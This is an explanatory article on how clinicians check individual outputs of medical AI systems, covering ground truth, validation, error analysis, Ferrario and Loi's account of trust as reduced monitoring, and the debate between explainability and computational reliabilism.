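# How clinicians check the outputs of medical AI: colleagues, data, bias and error analysis

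## What it means to check an AI's output in the clinic

Medical AI systems take in information about a patient, such as an X-ray, blood results or a written history, and return a diagnostic label, a risk score, a marked area on an image or a written recommendation. A clinician then usually decides what to do with this output. Checking it means looking for reasons to accept or reject it before acting. Clinicians can ask a colleague, go back to the patient's data, find out where the system tends to fail, or study any explanation that comes with the output. Philosophers, computer scientists and doctors disagree about how much each method helps, and about whether checking should happen at the bedside at all.

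*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a simple case. Bob, a lung specialist in a busy city hospital, needs to decide whether a chest X-ray shows COVID-19. He runs the image through the hospital's AI system for this task and gets a label. Nobody has confirmed a diagnosis yet, and he has to choose between acting on the label and acting on his own reading.

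For Ferrario, the episode begins when Bob decides to consult the system, because he then hands over the job of producing an accurate prediction. It ends when he decides whether to follow the label. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi instead said that reliance ends successfully when the physician accepts the output and brings it into the decision shared with the patient, and that a rejection interrupts it. On either account, any checking Bob does himself has to happen between the label's appearance and his decision.

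Reliance here means acting on the supposition that the output is good enough for the purpose at hand. It does not require belief, so Bob can doubt the label and still treat the patient as though it were right. Monitoring is the effort he makes, while relying on the AI, to find out whether the output is right and to step in if it is not. Bob puts a great deal of effort into this. He reads the system's documentation against the latest research, interrupts other lung specialists on their rounds to ask for second opinions, and gets a data engineer to build him an interface that shows, among other things, when the model is retrained. His colleagues rely on the same system just as appropriately with far less effort.

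### Why Bob cannot look up the answer

Measuring an output's accuracy means comparing it with the ground truth, the answer people treat as correct, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's verdict. Bob doesn't have the ground truth, and as Ferrario points out, he wouldn't need the AI if he did. He can order more tests, compare expert opinions or review past cases, but these take time and money. A label alone also doesn't show whether the case was an easy one. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a 2026 study, quotes a radiologist as saying, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

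Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, give an idea of how long the gap between an AI output and the ground truth lasts. They studied 920 adults in the emergency department of a Turkish teaching hospital who had a chest X-ray and then, within four hours, a CT scan, which picks up much that an X-ray misses. A commercial AI system, hChestXR, returned its output a median of 4 minutes after the X-ray. The CT scan followed at a median of 73 minutes, and the radiologist's report on it had a median turnaround of 146 minutes. A typical patient in this group therefore had an AI output but no ground truth for at least an hour. A patient who never has a CT scan may not get a comparable answer.

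Two of these patients show that when only one of the AI and the physician finds something on an X-ray, the disagreement alone does not indicate who is right. One was a 25-year-old man who was short of breath. hChestXR flagged a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) with a score of 91 out of 100. An emergency physician who later read the same X-ray for the study, without seeing the AI's output, found none, but the CT scan had shown one. The other patient was a 58-year-old man with a cough. The physician found atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, which the AI did not flag but the CT scan had shown.

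Ground truth is also less reliable than its name suggests. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, lists several reasons: imperfect tests, incomplete follow-up, disagreement between the people who assign the labels, and changing medical knowledge. The choice of ground truth can change a system's apparent error rate a good deal. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested hChestXR on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. The study used CT scans, as Damar and Yaman did, but a team of readers at each hospital also had to agree that an abnormality on the scan was reasonably visible on the X-ray. Nodules smaller than 6 mm did not count, and the AI had to mark the right place. Damar and Yaman used routine CT reports and counted a finding as present even where the radiologist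 had written "possible" or "not excludable".

Basar and colleagues scored 91 of hChestXR's 161 nodule or mass flags as wrong, while Damar and Yaman scored 11 of 73 as wrong. Both studies used the manufacturer's threshold, the score above which the AI flags a patient, and nodules were about equally common in the two groups. Differences in patients and equipment may account for much of the gap, but some of it may come from the scoring. A flag on a 5 mm nodule would be a correct detection in one study and a false alarm in the other.

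No one can tell how well Bob chose until the ground truth is known. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure such choices, uses the standard terms. Over-reliance is acting on a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it, is one cause of over-reliance. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones, regardless of how carefully the clinician checked them. Bob may check for an hour and still over-rely, or accept a correct label at a glance, and Ferrario allows that appropriate reliance can be accidental. So Bob can't directly follow the advice to "avoid over-reliance". He needs something he can observe now that tends to correlate with whether the output is right.

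### Three activities called validation

In writing about medical AI, "validation" can mean several different activities, and readers can easily mistake evidence from one for evidence from another.

Checking an AI's output often means testing the model before use. *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 paper on clinical prediction tools, distinguishes internal validation, which uses the population that supplied the development data, from external validation, which uses a different but related population. Models that do well in internal validation often do worse on other populations, and external validation studies are still fairly rare. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, a 2026 framework for radiology departments, recommends that hospitals also test models on their own patients. In all these tests, the ground truth is already known, and the result measures the model's performance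 across a group of patients.

Validation can also mean tracking performance across many patients once the system is in use. As diagnoses come in, the hospital compares them with the system's earlier outputs and watches for a decline. Performance can always decline because patients and medical practice change, which is why *From bedside to bench* holds that no tool is ever "fully validated". Radiologists often call this monitoring too, but it differs from what Bob does, because a hospital can track a system's error rate over thousands of patients without anyone double-checking the X-ray in front of him.

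When Ferrario and Loi write of validating an AI outcome, they mean checking a single output in use. They separate "in-vitro" interactions, in which physicians try out a system on test cases or train with it before clinical use, from "in-situ" interactions with real patients. Bob is checking one label in situ, without ground truth. A system can pass every test before use and maintain its performance for years but still give this patient a wrong label, while a poor system can label him correctly.

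### The checks, and what they are evidence about

One way to check a single output is to look at an explanation, which is information about why the model gave that output or how the model works in general. For example, a heatmap can colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the label. A box drawn around a suspected nodule is part of the output, because it shows where the finding is without showing what led to it. An explanation-based check judges an output by whether its explanation makes medical sense. If a heatmap highlighted the patient's shoulder and left the lungs dark, a clinician might well reject the label.

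Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for monitoring an AI less, and in making that argument they name several checks other than explanation methods. The table groups these checks by what they provide evidence about.

| Check | What it looks at | Evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion with a colleague | The same X-ray or the same patient, through a second pair of eyes | This output |
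| Discussion with the patient, or with a surrogate who speaks for the patient | Symptoms and history, which may contradict what the AI received | This output |
| Data quality | Whether the AI received the right image and the right values | This output |
| Discussion with a data engineer | How the system works, its updates and its known faults | Mostly a class of outputs |
| Possible bias in the training data | Which patients the data leave out or misrepresent | A class of outputs |
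| Performance trade-offs | Which kind of error the threshold makes more common | A class of outputs |
| Error analysis | Where, how and why the model's wrong outputs arise | A class of outputs |

Ferrario and Loi's original list is a single sentence of examples, and they do not explain how any of these would settle a doubtful case. The list also includes debugging the system to investigate matters such as accountability, which concerns who answers for an output more than whether the output is right. Some entries could fit in more than one row. "Data quality" may refer to the data that trained the model, in which case it belongs with bias. It may also refer to the input data. If a data engineer finds that Bob's image reached the system upside down, that tells Bob something about this particular output.

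Some checks that bear on this output can give Bob evidence that it is false, while others only remove his reason to believe it. If the AI's label is COVID-19 and a colleague reads the X-ray as clear, Bob has a reason to think the label is false, and how strong a reason depends on how good the colleague is. If he instead discovers that the image belongs to another patient, he loses the support that the label seemed to offer and is back where he was before he consulted the system, with no new reason to think his own patient is free of COVID-19.

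Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state that reliability belongs to a process repeated over many cases, not to any single instance of it. A reliable process still produces some wrong outputs. On their account, its reliability justifies accepting an output, but the justification is defeasible, meaning that further evidence can overturn it. To apply evidence about a class of cases to this patient, Bob has to assume that the patient resembles those cases in whatever ways affect the error rate. The results of Basar and colleagues show how much this assumption can matter. Across their four hospitals, 43% of nodule or mass flags were correct, but the share ranged from 13% to 69% in individual hospitals. A clinician who knows only the overall figure could greatly overestimate or underestimate how often the flags are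 correct at their own hospital.

Knowing the hospital's own figure helps, but it doesn't settle how likely the AI is to be wrong about a particular patient. Suppose an error analysis finds many mistakes on X-rays from portable machines and few on patients over seventy. Bob's patient is seventy-five and was X-rayed with a portable machine, so it is unclear which error rate applies. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups, and the estimated risk changes with the group one picks. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) conclude from this problem that a truly individual risk does not exist.

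They also measured how much good models' risk estimates can differ for the same patient. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the modelling method, the handling of the data, the hospital that supplied the training data and the sample of patients drawn from it. They then ran all the models on the same 100 patients. The models' average score for ranking malignant tumours above benign ones was above 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but their estimates for a single patient were often far apart. Even when each model was trained on 10,000 synthetic patient records, the middle 95% of the estimates for a patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for one patient. If surgery were recommended at a risk of 10% or more, an average of 11% of the models would have given a different recommendation from the majority for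 any given patient.

When the researchers varied only the sample of patients, the average range at that training size was 4 points and the dissenting share was 1%, so more data of the same kind would not have closed the gap. These differences don't mean that a particular estimate is wrong, and Barreñada and colleagues still think a model with demonstrated benefit across a population is worth using. But a clinician normally sees only one model's estimate, with no indication of what an equally good model would have given.

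Clinicians use both kinds of evidence, often without distinguishing them. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, a 2026 interview study, doctors gained confidence when the AI's output matched their own reading or the radiologist's report. Such agreement is evidence about the particular output, but it can be weaker than it feels. Damar and Yaman found that the AI and the physician both missed 22 of the 98 nodules or masses seen on CT, though some of these may have been invisible on any X-ray. Another doctor in the interview study had attended a briefing on the tool's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, and concluded that an X-ray was "most likely to be normal when it's reported normal". The briefing was about a group of patients, so this conclusion, which may well have been right, holds for the next patient only if that patient resembles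 those in the test and the disease is about as common in this clinic as it was among them.

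## The view that outputs should be checked in use, with or without explanations

Bob seems to trust the AI less than his colleagues do, although they all rely on it. Some philosophers draw on this kind of everyday observation to define trust as relying on something with little monitoring. Under this definition, the common claim that explanations foster trust in AI means that an explanation gives a clinician good reason to check less. Ferrario and Loi reject that claim. In their view, clinicians still have to check outputs in use, and studying an explanation is one way to do so, which clinicians may or may not need.

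### Trust as reliance with little monitoring

*How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, who wrote in 2013 that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". Her earlier work instead emphasized accepting the risk of being let down by the other person. Leaving that person unsupervised is only one way of being exposed to that risk.

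In 2010 another philosopher, Mariarosaria Taddeo, applied a similar idea to software agents that pass tasks to one another and choose partners by their past performance. Taddeo treats trust as a property of the delegation, not a second relationship alongside it. An agent that trusts its partner saves the effort of doing or supervising the task. A common objection to talk of trusting machines is that they have no goodwill or sense of obligation. Taddeo's account avoids this objection because, if trust describes how someone relies on a thing, the thing doesn't need either.

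Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, distinguish three forms of trust. Simple trust is a willingness to rely on something without monitoring it, whatever one believes about it. Reflective trust is the belief that something is trustworthy, which a person can hold while still checking it a great deal. Paradigmatic trust combines the two.

In their 2022 paper, Ferrario and Loi add that the physician's belief in the AI has to be the reason for the reduced monitoring. For example, a physician may believe in an AI after reading about its good test results, but still want to check its outputs and have a job that leaves no freedom to do so. The belief is then not the reason the physician doesn't monitor the AI. Ferrario and Loi also require the physician to have good grounds for the belief, and the AI's actual trustworthiness to cause it, so that the physician would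 think less of a worse AI.

### Four physicians

Crossing the belief with the amount of monitoring gives Ferrario and Loi four types of physician.

| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-founded belief that the AI is trustworthy** | Technology-savvy, trained physician (paradigmatic trust) | Critical, careful physician (reflective trust only) |
| **No such belief** | Naive enthusiast (simple trust, or paradigmatic trust on poor grounds) | Sceptical physician (little or no trust) |

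The trained physician has used the AI many times, knows its error patterns and has discussed its internal logic in depth with the engineers who designed it. The careful physician thinks the AI does what it promises if someone skilled watches for obvious errors. The enthusiast has heard good things from colleagues or likes the interface. The sceptic started the job a few days ago and has never used the tool.

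The trained physician and the enthusiast both glance at the label and move on, and on a run of easy cases both may do equally well. An observer who saw only how much each of them checked couldn't tell them apart. The difference is that the trained physician had earlier studied errors and questioned engineers, both of which are on Ferrario and Loi's list of ways to monitor an AI. Justified low monitoring therefore tends to follow a period of high monitoring, by the physician or by someone whose findings the physician has good reason to accept.

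The sceptic's position is also more reasonable than the label suggests. Ferrario and Loi agree that someone with no experience of a tool may be right not to trust it, and that heavy checking is then a sensible way to decide whether to consult other physicians instead. Bob is probably closest to the careful physician. He accepts that the evidence supports the AI's accuracy but says "you can never be too sure".

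### Why an explanation does not justify checking less

An explanation can foster a physician's trust in this sense only if it supports a well-founded belief that the AI is trustworthy and that belief leads the physician to monitor the AI less. Ferrario and Loi find neither condition plausible.

Ferrario and Loi argue that physicians could have good reason to check a model's outputs less without ever seeing an explanation, because they can get evidence elsewhere. Developers can measure how often a model is right without knowing why it is right, which is the starting point of a position called computational reliabilism. Once the model is in use, physicians also have the other checks on Ferrario and Loi's list. Ferrario and Loi also compare a model that offers explanations but has passed tests only on limited datasets with an unexplained model that has succeeded on many more cases, and more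 varied ones. Physicians may find the first model easier to accept, but they would have no good reason to check it less than the second.

Explanations are not sufficient either. An explanation helps a physician understand the AI but doesn't change its accuracy. Ferrario and Loi mention a physician who stops validating outputs because a new feature displays summary statistics about the training data. These statistics don't make the checks redundant, and Ferrario and Loi class the physician's response as overtrust. They accept that real physicians may well react this way, since their argument rests on definitions and can't predict behaviour.

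A physician who finds an output suspicious can study the explanation to decide whether the output is valid or mistaken. This is a form of monitoring, since it takes time and attention and the physician does it because the output might be wrong. A physician who examines a heatmap for every X-ray monitors the AI more than one who reads only the label, and so, by definition, trusts it less.

Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations can help developers find and fix faults before a model reaches the clinic. But they argue that tests of the repaired model, rather than the explanations, then justify relying on it, and that a physician who knows the test results does not need to know whether the developers used heatmaps.

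The argument takes away any special status that explanations had, but it doesn't rank them below the other checks. A colleague's second opinion is also neither necessary nor sufficient for checking less, since a physician could find good reasons elsewhere and the colleague could be wrong. The same is true of the other checks on the list. The argument also assumes, without showing, that some combination of these checks can justify less monitoring.

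Whether explanations increase trust also depends on how trust is defined. *Between map and maze*, a review of how publications on healthcare AI use the word, found that 12 of 82 treated trust as a belief or confidence in the AI and 19 as an attitude, often a willingness to trust. Someone who means confidence by "trust" could accept Ferrario and Loi's whole argument and still say that a good explanation increases trust. For the same reason, a survey in which clinicians report more trust after seeing explanations may be no evidence of how much they check the AI's outputs.

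### The AI and its user as one unit

Ferrario and Loi do think that explanations can support another kind of trust. Patients usually deal with a physician who uses an AI, and what matters to them is how often the two together get the answer right. The reliability of this pair, which Ferrario and Loi call the AI-user dyad, depends on the AI's accuracy and on how well the physician spots its mistakes. An explanation can't improve the AI's accuracy on the case at hand, but it might help the physician spot a mistake.

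Their example is an experienced dermatologist who consults an AI that labels images of skin lesions as cancer or no cancer. The two disagree about a patient. The dermatologist is inclined to ignore the AI but hesitates, because on average it is more accurate than physicians with similar experience. An explanation method then highlights the pixels that contributed most to the AI's label, which are far from the lesion. The dermatologist thinks those pixels are very unlikely to be related to the disease and keeps the original diagnosis.

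This would resolve an apparent paradox. Patients can have good reason to trust the dyad precisely because the dermatologist doesn't fully trust the AI.

But the example doesn't include a biopsy, so we don't know whether the dermatologist was right. Overruling the AI because its highlighted pixels fall outside the lesion makes the dermatologist and the AI together more reliable only if this happens more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Suppose the two disagree about 100 lesions. There are only two possible labels, so either the dermatologist or the AI is right about each one. If the AI is right about 60, a dermatologist who always defers to it gets 60 right.

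Suppose the highlighted pixels stray in 30 of the AI's 40 errors but in only 10 of its 60 correct outputs. A dermatologist who overrules the AI whenever they stray, and otherwise follows it, gets 80 right by catching 30 errors and keeping 50 correct outputs. But if the pixels stray in half of the errors and half of the correct outputs, the same policy gets only 50 right, fewer than the 60 the dermatologist would get by always following the AI. Ferrario and Loi say that explanations could be key to the dyad's reliability only to the extent that they help physicians detect errors, which is a matter for experiments.

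They go a little further and suggest that patients could treat explainability as a proxy for the reliability of the physician-AI dyad. Developers can test an AI on thousands of stored cases, but test data on a particular physician working with a particular AI are much harder to produce, and a physician with poor results would have reason to keep them private. The proxy is useful only if explanations do improve physicians' decisions. The argument also applies equally to other ways of improving the dyad's reliability, such as having a colleague who notices that the AI has mistaken a hair for part of a lesion.

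### Putting a number on trust

The four physicians monitor either a little or a lot. Loi and colleagues replace these two levels with a continuous scale, on which trust depends on how much someone plans to spend on monitoring and how much they expect to gain from relying. Let G be the gain if the AI (or person) succeeds, L the loss if it fails, and p the user's own estimate of the probability of success. The stakes, S, are

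S = pG − (1 − p)L

"Stakes" usually means the amount at risk, but here it means the expected net gain, so a larger possible loss makes S smaller. The account applies only when S is positive. Two axioms connect S to trust:

- With the perceived reliability unchanged, more monitoring means less trust.
- With monitoring unchanged, greater stakes mean more trust.

Many formulas would satisfy both axioms. To choose among them, Loi and colleagues assume that each small increase in monitoring lowers trust by an amount that is inversely proportional to the stakes and also depends on the current level of trust. A parameter, q, controls how it depends on that level. Trust is 1 when there is no monitoring and falls towards 0 as monitoring grows. If m is the planned cost of monitoring, in the same units as G and L, then for q = 2 the rate of change of trust, T, is −T²/S. Solving this gives

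T = 1 / (1 + I), where I is the integral of 1/S from 0 to m

The calculation is simplest if p stays the same however much the user monitors. Suppose Bob and a colleague each think the AI has a 95% chance of being right about a patient, that a correct output is worth 100 units to them, and that acting on a wrong one would lose them 400. Then S = 95 − 20 = 75, and because S is constant, I is m divided by 75. The colleague spends 15 units on checking, which gives I = 0.2 and a trust level of 0.83. Bob spends 75 units, as much as he expects to gain from relying on the AI, which gives I = 1 and a trust level of 0.5.

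The table adds a user who thinks the AI has only a 90% chance of being right, which lowers S to 50.

| Cost of monitoring | Trust if p = 0.95 | Trust if p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Trust decreases from top to bottom in each column, as the first axiom requires. Wherever there is any monitoring, trust is also lower in the right-hand column, as the second axiom requires. With these gains and losses, a user who thought the AI had an 80% chance or less of being right would have no positive stakes and therefore no level of trust.

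A constant p is unrealistic, because a user who thought checking couldn't improve the chance of success would have no reason to check. Loi and colleagues let p rise with planned monitoring. In their example, Claire, a chief executive, relies on her employees to finish a project that would bring in $150,000 if it succeeded and lose $100,000 if it failed. She thinks they have a 60% chance of success without supervision and an 86% chance if she spends $65,000 on supervision. At that level of spending, the stakes are $115,000, and her trust for q = 2 is 0.55.

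If Claire had put their chances at 86% with or without supervision, the same spending would have given a score of about 0.64. Her score is lower because the integral covers every lower level of monitoring as well as the one she chose, and much of her confidence comes from the supervision itself. A clinician who is sure of an AI's outputs only after long checks would score low for the same reason.

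The scale has two weaknesses as a guide to clinical checking. First, it measures how much someone trusts, not how much they should. The naive enthusiast, who checks nothing, scores 1 as long as the stakes are positive, and so does the trained physician if training has made checks unnecessary. Second, it counts only the monitoring planned at the start, so it leaves out the extra checking when a clinician who meant to glance at an output notices something odd and spends half an hour on it.

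Choosing q is also difficult. If q is close to 1 instead of 2, Claire's trust drops from 0.55 to 0.43, although nothing about her or her employees has changed. Loi and colleagues propose finding the right q for her by asking how much she would trust her team at very low levels of monitoring. The method therefore needs her own rating of her trust to calculate her trust. Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the framework systematically with real users, and that it still lacks an account of how people arrive at p. The formula makes the definition precise, but a trust level of 0.83 has no established clinical meaning yet.

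### Appropriate, efficient and calibrated reliance

Ferrario (2026) uses Bob to show why the amount of monitoring matters. Bob relies on the AI as appropriately as his colleagues do, but with far more monitoring. Ferrario concludes that people expect reliance to be efficient as well as appropriate. Reliance is efficient when people get the result they want with little waste, which Ferrario equates with relying appropriately at a high level of trust.

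On this account, trust can rise because a user monitors the AI less or becomes more confident in it. The second matters in hospitals that require checks. Bob's hospital requires him to carry out a series of checks and to record his treatment decisions and the reasons for them, so he can't monitor the AI any less than that. His trust can still grow if experience leads him to think the AI is more accurate.

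Reliance also has to be calibrated, meaning that users rely on the AI because they have correctly assessed its actual capabilities. Without this condition, someone who never checks outputs and happens to meet only correct ones would count as an ideal user, since they rely on the AI appropriately and with little effort. Calibration does not guarantee a correct output for a single patient, because, as Ferrario notes, even a trustworthy AI can make an isolated error.

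These three conditions are more useful for describing good reliance than for achieving it. Bob's extra checks are wasteful because his colleagues are assumed to do equally well without them. A real clinician doesn't know this in advance. Finding out would require comparing clinicians who check a lot with those who check little, on patients whose diagnoses later became known, and it might take a very large number of patients to detect a difference in rare errors.

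Bob would not have relied on the AI for one hard-to-classify image without first consulting his custom interface, which gave him information about the system's accuracy and safety. Using the interface counted as monitoring and lowered his trust on that occasion. But Ferrario argues that what Bob learned may justify relying on the AI with less monitoring in future, or none.

Explanations could work in the same way, and Ferrario seems to have changed position on this since the 2022 paper. In that paper, Ferrario and Loi held that an explanation could increase trust in future interactions only if it had led to a more reliable model during debugging. The 2026 paper leaves the question open and proposes an experiment. Researchers would follow two groups of clinicians over repeated use, one with a standard AI and the other with an AI that also explained how a different input would have changed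 the output. The explanations might lower trust at first, because reading them takes time, and raise it later if clinicians found they needed to check less.

### Whether monitoring excludes trust

Not all philosophers accept that trust and monitoring are opposed. Gordon (2022), in *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, separates two versions of the idea. The strong version holds that a person who monitors how someone performs a task is thereby not trusting them with it at that moment, as when parents watch their babysitter through a hidden camera. The moderate version holds only that monitoring erodes trust.

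Gordon's main evidence against the moderate version comes from couples therapy after an affair. Therapists often support a period of checking, in which the unfaithful partner might keep receipts or give the other free access to their phone. Promises are weak evidence at this stage, so the betrayed partner needs another kind. The therapists also set a time limit and reduce the checks gradually, because permanent surveillance would stop the couple from recovering. Gordon concludes that monitoring is plausibly indispensable to rebuilding such trust. If the betrayed partner keeps some trust while checking, the strong version is false too.

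Loi and colleagues can accept most of this. On their scale, someone can trust and monitor at once, as Bob does at 0.5. They also treat a long relationship as a series of separate acts of reliance, so heavy monitoring in one can lead to lighter monitoring in the next. Ferrario and Loi make a similar reply to the objection that successful checks build trust. They argue that monitoring can't raise the level of trust someone had while doing it, though it can affect what they do afterwards.

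Gordon also describes a new CIA recruit with an excellent record. An experienced officer shadows her until she has proved competent, because lives depend on her work and the agency needs more evidence than a good CV. A hospital does much the same when it double-reads a new AI's outputs for the first few months. The analogy with couples is looser. One reason for therapists to limit the checks is that a partner may resent being watched, which doesn't apply to an AI.

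Involuntary monitoring is a harder case for the measure. Gordon imagines someone who gives a reliable relative a task and then can't avoid watching them do it. If the observer has no suspicions, watching doesn't seem to reduce their trust. The checks that Bob's hospital requires are similar, except that they take time and so count as a cost. Two clinicians could be equally confident in the same AI but get different trust scores because one hospital has stricter rules. Loi and colleagues advise comparing scores only between people in the same context, which may rule out this comparison, but then the scores can't show whether clinicians at one hospital trust an AI more than those at another.

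### When everyone checks less

Monitoring less saves effort for a clinician with good grounds for trusting a system, but it may also have drawbacks once developers can respond to it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a repeated game in which users decide whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check it, while developers choose between a safe system and a cheaper, unsafe one. In one strategy, which resembles the trained physician's, the user checks every round until the system has been safe for a set number of consecutive rounds, then checks only occasionally. If an occasional check reveals an unsafe system, the user goes back to checking every round.

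The strategy requires few checks when the developer is honest. Over 100 rounds, a user who checked every round until 10 had been safe, and then checked with a probability of 10%, would make about 19 checks on average. The strategy still puts pressure on the developer to make the system safe, because in the model an unsafe developer loses such users after a single round. If users always adopt and never check, the unsafe system is more profitable whenever the penalty for it is smaller than the cost of making it safe.

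Bashir and colleagues found that, in the long run, users in the game either avoided unsafe systems, widely adopted unsafe systems, or widely adopted safe ones. They widely adopted safe systems when penalties for unsafe systems exceeded the extra cost of safety and users could still realistically check at least occasionally. If something similar holds for medical AI, some of Bob's apparently wasted effort may benefit other people's patients, provided he reports what he finds. But checking is easier in the model than in a clinic. A check in the game shows whether the developer has been safe, whereas Bob's checks often leave him unsure about even one label, and even a carefully made AI will produce some wrong labels.

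*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) presents a related model that shows why occasional checks are worth keeping. Agents that monitor a partner until they have established trust, and only periodically afterwards, can do well enough for their strategy to spread, but the partner can exploit them once they stop checking every round. Users of a medical AI face the same risk even if the AI has no intention to exploit them. The AI's accuracy may fall when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients, and a clinician who had good reason to stop checking last year could miss the change.

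## Two rival views: judge the explanation, or test the system beforehand

Ferrario and Loi treat explanations as an optional aid to checking, but other writers take firmer positions. Some argue that clinicians who are responsible for a decision must be able to inspect the basis for it, which makes explanations nearly essential. Others argue that clinicians are justified in believing an output if the system that produced it has been proven reliable, and that this can be proven without looking inside the system.

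### The case for inspecting the grounds

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, compare medical AI with laboratory tests. A doctor who receives a blood result can find out which chemical reactions the test relies on, but can't explain why this patient's sample gave this number. Amann and colleagues use the comparison to distinguish two levels of explainability. General explanations describe how a system reaches its conclusions overall, for instance by ranking its most important inputs. Case-level explanations identify the inputs that mattered most for one patient. AI systems can often provide both, while laboratory tests provide only general explanations.

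Amann and colleagues claim that explanations of individual predictions can reveal when one is likely to be false, for example when a patient is unlike the people in the training data. Suppose a model usually estimates the risk of a serious infection from temperature, heart rate and blood results. For one patient, the explanation shows that nearly all of the risk score came from her age, 101. The model probably learned from very few people that old, so the clinician has a specific reason to doubt the score. Without the explanation, the clinician might have noticed only that the score seemed high.

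Amann and colleagues don't expect explanations to expose every kind of error. Systematic errors arise when the training data misrepresent some patients, and an explanation may show that the model is using the wrong information about them. They think clinicians will find random errors, which come from noise and recording mistakes, much harder to identify. If the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt a closer look.

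Amann and colleagues argue that explanation methods let developers find faults before clinical testing, which saves time and money. One of their examples is a model from Mount Sinai hospital that identified high-risk patients from their X-rays very well. It had learned to recognize the X-ray machine that the hospital used for intensive care patients, and its performance fell sharply elsewhere. But a test at a second hospital exposes the same fault without any explanation, so the example also supports those who would rather test the system.

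The argument from accountability depends less on how many errors explanations catch. A clinician who sees only a label can accept or reject it but can't say what is wrong with it. Amann and colleagues warn that physicians may then follow the machine dogmatically to avoid having their decisions questioned. An explanation lets them judge whether the AI's reasons make clinical sense and helps them explain their decision afterwards to a patient or a court. Amann and colleagues cite legal scholars who expect contract and tort law to require explainability, but they also found in 2020 that the American and European rules on medical devices were vague on the point.

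Amann and colleagues also consider the objection that doctors often use treatments that seem to work without knowing why. They reply that this doesn't justify doing without an explanation when one is available, because that would knowingly weaken the physician's ability to catch misclassified patients. Their requirement is therefore weaker than it first sounds. In discussing the law, they accept that performance is enough where no explanation is possible, which is in tension with their conclusion that explainability is a necessary characteristic of clinical AI.

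Finally, they argue that patients must understand a procedure's nature and risks to consent to it, and physicians can't explain what they don't know. The system may also be designed for a goal the patient doesn't share. For example, an AI designed to maximize survival could recommend a treatment that someone who cares more about avoiding suffering would refuse.

These points seem to support general explanations more than case-level ones. Amann and colleagues say that physicians should at least be able to tell patients what the system takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A patient can learn from a sentence in the documentation that a system optimizes for survival, but not from a heatmap.

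Amann and colleagues reached these conclusions by analysing concepts and earlier literature, so their claim about revealing false predictions still needed testing on clinicians. They also observe that physicians will rarely have time to analyse in depth why they disagree with an AI, and they count this against systems that give only an output. But reading and judging an explanation takes time too.

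### The case for testing the process

The rival view comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. A large simulation performs far more steps than anyone could follow, so scientists would rarely be justified in believing a result if they had to check every step first. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, avoid this conclusion with computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable computational process, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time.

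They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. One good espresso could come from a reliable machine or, by luck, from an unreliable one. The two cups may taste the same, but the next cup is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable. In the same way, for computer results:

P(next result is trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next result is trustworthy, given an unreliable process that got lucky)

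Nobody needs to know how the machine works to benefit from this, but they do need evidence that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such evidence, which Durán now calls reliability indicators:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its own mathematical model correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
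- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. One team compared two differently constructed simulations of an epidemic in Italy.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which shows which methods have worked.
- Expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak by itself, because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

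Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the indicators show that dose-AI is reliable, staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right, even though they can't say how the system arrived at it. Durán and Jongsma compare this with MRI scanners, which physicians operate responsibly without fully understanding how they work.

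"Most of the time" is a low standard for chemotherapy. A system that got only 51% of doses right would meet it, but no hospital would use that system. Durán and Formanek don't say how reliable a process has to be for a given purpose. They also don't say how much each indicator should count, so two careful people could examine the same evidence about dose-AI and disagree about whether it is reliable enough.

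Models that all perform well across a group can also disagree about a single patient, as the ovarian tumour models of Barreñada and colleagues did. A clinician deciding about surgery may therefore have a justified belief that is still unreliable for that patient.

### Why accuracy is not enough for reliabilists either

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, revises the theory and sorts the indicators into three types, which concern the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific knowledge built into it, and other people's scrutiny of it through debate, testing and replication. The indicators can also count against a system. Durán's example is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose developers didn't test its software thoroughly and which gave patients radiation overdoses.

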